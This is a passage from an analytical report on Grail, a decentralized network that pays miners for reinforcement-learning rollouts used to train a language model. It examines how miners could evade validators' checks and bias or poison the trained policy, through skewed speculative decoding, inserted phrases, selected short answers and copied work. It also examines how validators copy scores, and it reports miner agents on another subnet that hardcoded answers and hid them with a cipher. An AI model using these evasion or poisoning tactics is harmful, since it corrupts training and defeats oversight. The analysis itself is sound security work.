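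The check can miss text that differs only slightly from what the policy would generate. Templar Research says it has not formally ruled out abuse of speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Done properly, this does not change the large model's distribution. If the small model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the large one gives it 0.3, the software should accept the proposal half the time, so that the token appears 30% of the time. A miner that accepted every proposal would generate text faster, but the token would appear 60% of the time, and the policy would be trained on the small model's distribution.

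### Training before the checks are finished

Grail's trainer uses some rollouts before validators have checked them, because waiting would leave the trainer idle or make the rollouts another window older. It takes these unchecked rollouts only from miners with a good record.

Templar Research argues that a trusted miner that starts cheating can do little harm, because validators catch incorrect rollouts in the next window and penalize the miner, which limits the effect to one window of training. It reports that this did not destabilize learning in its experiments.

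The limit of one window applies only if the validators catch the miner. If they don't sample an altered rollout, or their checks cannot detect the alteration, the miner can submit more. Catching the miner also does not undo the update. Templar Research describes no procedure for restoring earlier weights, so whatever the policy learned in that window stays until later training changes it.

A banned miner can also return after about two hours, or 20 windows. If the trainer trusted it again immediately, a miner that cheated in every window it could enter would reach the trainer about 11 times a day, which is more than 30 updates at about three per window. The phrase attack by Blagoev and colleagues needed about 40 updates, but those were consecutive, with no clean windows between them. If regaining trust took longer, the miner would have much less effect.

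The argument also assumes that penalties keep miners honest. Suppose cheating multiplies a miner's score by g, and the validators catch it with probability q in each window. A miner that gets caught loses its pay for that window and the next 20. Cheating then pays on average if

g · (1 − q) / (1 + 20q) > 1

Suppose cheating lets a small miner submit 20% more rollouts. If pay were proportional to the number of rollouts, g would be 1.2, and cheating would be profitable only if the chance of getting caught was below 0.9% per window. Under the fourth-power rule, g is 2.07, and cheating is profitable if that chance is below 4.9%. The rule that discourages splitting therefore also makes cheating profitable at about five times the risk of getting caught. This leaves out any lasting damage to the miner's record, which would make cheating less attractive.

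Grail's results are better evidence of stable learning than of an unbiased policy, because an inserted phrase could spread with little effect on test scores. Over 100 windows, or about ten hours, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 12.7% to 47.6% on the MATH test and from 57.9% to 72.2% on GSM8K. A conventional run with fresh rollouts gave similar results. The Grail figures come from a single run on the live network.

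### What payment per rollout selects for

No published study measures how grail's payment rule affected the rollouts that honest-looking miners chose to submit, so what follows is an inference from the rule.

The rule heavily penalizes some kinds of selection. A miner that submits only one of every two answers it generates has half as many rollouts to submit, which cuts its raw score to a sixteenth. Submitting only the longest of every 80 answers, as in the long-answer attack, would divide the score by about 41 million. An attacker might accept the lost income, but the trainer also uses validators' scores to decide which miners to trust, so the attacker would probably lose influence too.

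Selecting answers raises a miner's reward when it saves computing power. Suppose half of a policy's answers take 200 tokens and half take 800. A miner that finishes every answer generates an average of 500 tokens per rollout. If it abandons each answer that passes 200 tokens, two attempts use 400 tokens and yield one finished rollout on average. It can then submit 25% more rollouts, which raises a small miner's raw score by a factor of 2.4. The trainer would receive only short answers, all of them genuine samples that pass grail's checks, and the policy would drift toward shorter answers.

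For the same reason, miners would gain by skipping assigned prompts that need long answers, if the network let them. Hard problems would then be missing from training more often than easy ones. Templar Research warns that a push for throughput could lead miners to sample too aggressively. It planned to change the plausibility check to tolerate small departures from the policy and penalize large ones.

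Paying miners per rollout probably biases their submissions toward whatever takes little compute to generate, but it gives them no reason to favor a particular opinion, phrase or programming library. A network could weaken that bias by paying per token, but miners would then gain by padding their answers.

### Copied work

A miner could avoid generating a rollout by submitting one that already exists. Grail's validators check that each prompt is the one assigned to that miner, which should stop miners from copying answers that others gave to different prompts. Templar Research does not mention duplicates within a miner's own submissions.

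Duplicate submissions would affect the policy as well as payouts. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, the formula for a poisoned group gives a push of 0.24 toward that answer's wording. If the miner replaces three of the failures with copies of the correct answer, the push rises to 0.43, which also reinforces any oddities in the copied text more strongly.

First-hand evidence of such tricks comes from a different subnet, where miners submit shopping agents and the best agent earns the tokens. Schilbe reports in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* that agents doing no shopping dominated the rankings within weeks. They matched each test question to a stored product number, gave the single word "Processing" as their reasoning, and scored above 90%. When the operators began to look for stored answers, some miners disguised theirs with a simple cipher.

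The operators now catch resubmitted agents by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of each file. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this catches only exact copies. They also scan the code for known tricks, have a language model judge the agents' reasoning, and run the final round on problems that nobody has seen. According to Schilbe, who helps run the subnet, agents that did well on the public problems in the first three rounds generally did well on the hidden ones too, though three rounds is a short trial.

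Hidden problems suit that subnet better than grail because validators can test a finished shopping agent on any problem, while a grail miner has to read the prompt to answer it. Grail's trainer could still use newly written problems instead of a public dataset, which would at least prevent miners from looking up the solutions.

### Copied scores

Validators can also avoid work by copying other validators' scores, which Bittensor records publicly, instead of checking rollouts themselves. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, last updated in August 2026, acknowledges that copying has sometimes paid better than honest validation.

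A validator that copies others' scores can earn more than honest validators because the rules reward agreement with the median. Suppose three validators with equal stakes judge two equally good miners. Because of chance differences in what they sampled, they score the miners 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.4 and 0.6. The median for each miner is 0.5. The chain lowers any score above the median to 0.5, which leaves the validators with totals of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. A copier that submits the medians keeps a total of 1.0, so it earns 11% more for the same stake than two of the three honest validators, and it has no computing costs.

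Copied scores can affect the policy in grail because they help determine which miners the trainer trusts. If only one or two validators check rollouts and the others copy their scores, the copies add apparent agreement but no further scrutiny. Bittensor warns that bad miners can then last longer than they should.

To counter copying, Bittensor encrypts new scores and reveals them later, so a copier has only old scores to use. The delay is at least one 72-minute scoring period, or 12 grail windows. If the miners' performance has changed in the meantime, the copier's scores will be far from the median and its pay will fall.

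Hiding scores fails as a remedy if the rankings barely change, as Bittensor also acknowledges. Opentensor's working paper, *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor*, used three days of data from May 2024 to estimate that scores on eight subnets would have to stay hidden for 5 to 15 rounds. A second measure, which adjusts how fast validators' earnings respond to their latest scores, reduced this to between 3 and 11 rounds. In a simulation, though, that measure eventually helped the copier when the miners' performance had changed only a little. The paper also leaves out the subnets where neither measure was enough, so its results make the problem look easier to solve than it is.

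Grail's payment rule could make copying harder to prevent. If one miner is much faster than the rest, the rule's fourth power gives it nearly all of the score in every window. Old scores would then be almost as accurate as new ones, so a validator that copied them would lose little. During a ban, the copier might keep giving a high score to the miner that honest validators had just caught.

### Grail since April 2026

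It is unclear whether the grail network is still running. When its operator, Covenant, left Bittensor, it accused Bittensor co-founder Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's three subnets. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves says he has no power to do this. He says he sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because the subnets were not running and were burning nearly all of the miners' pay.

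If Steeves is right, grail's miners by then had little or nothing to gain from gaming the rules. Covenant's code is public, and by May other developers had begun training a 1-billion-parameter model on the subnet that had hosted Covenant's pre-training project, according to Gaspar. No similar revival of grail is known.
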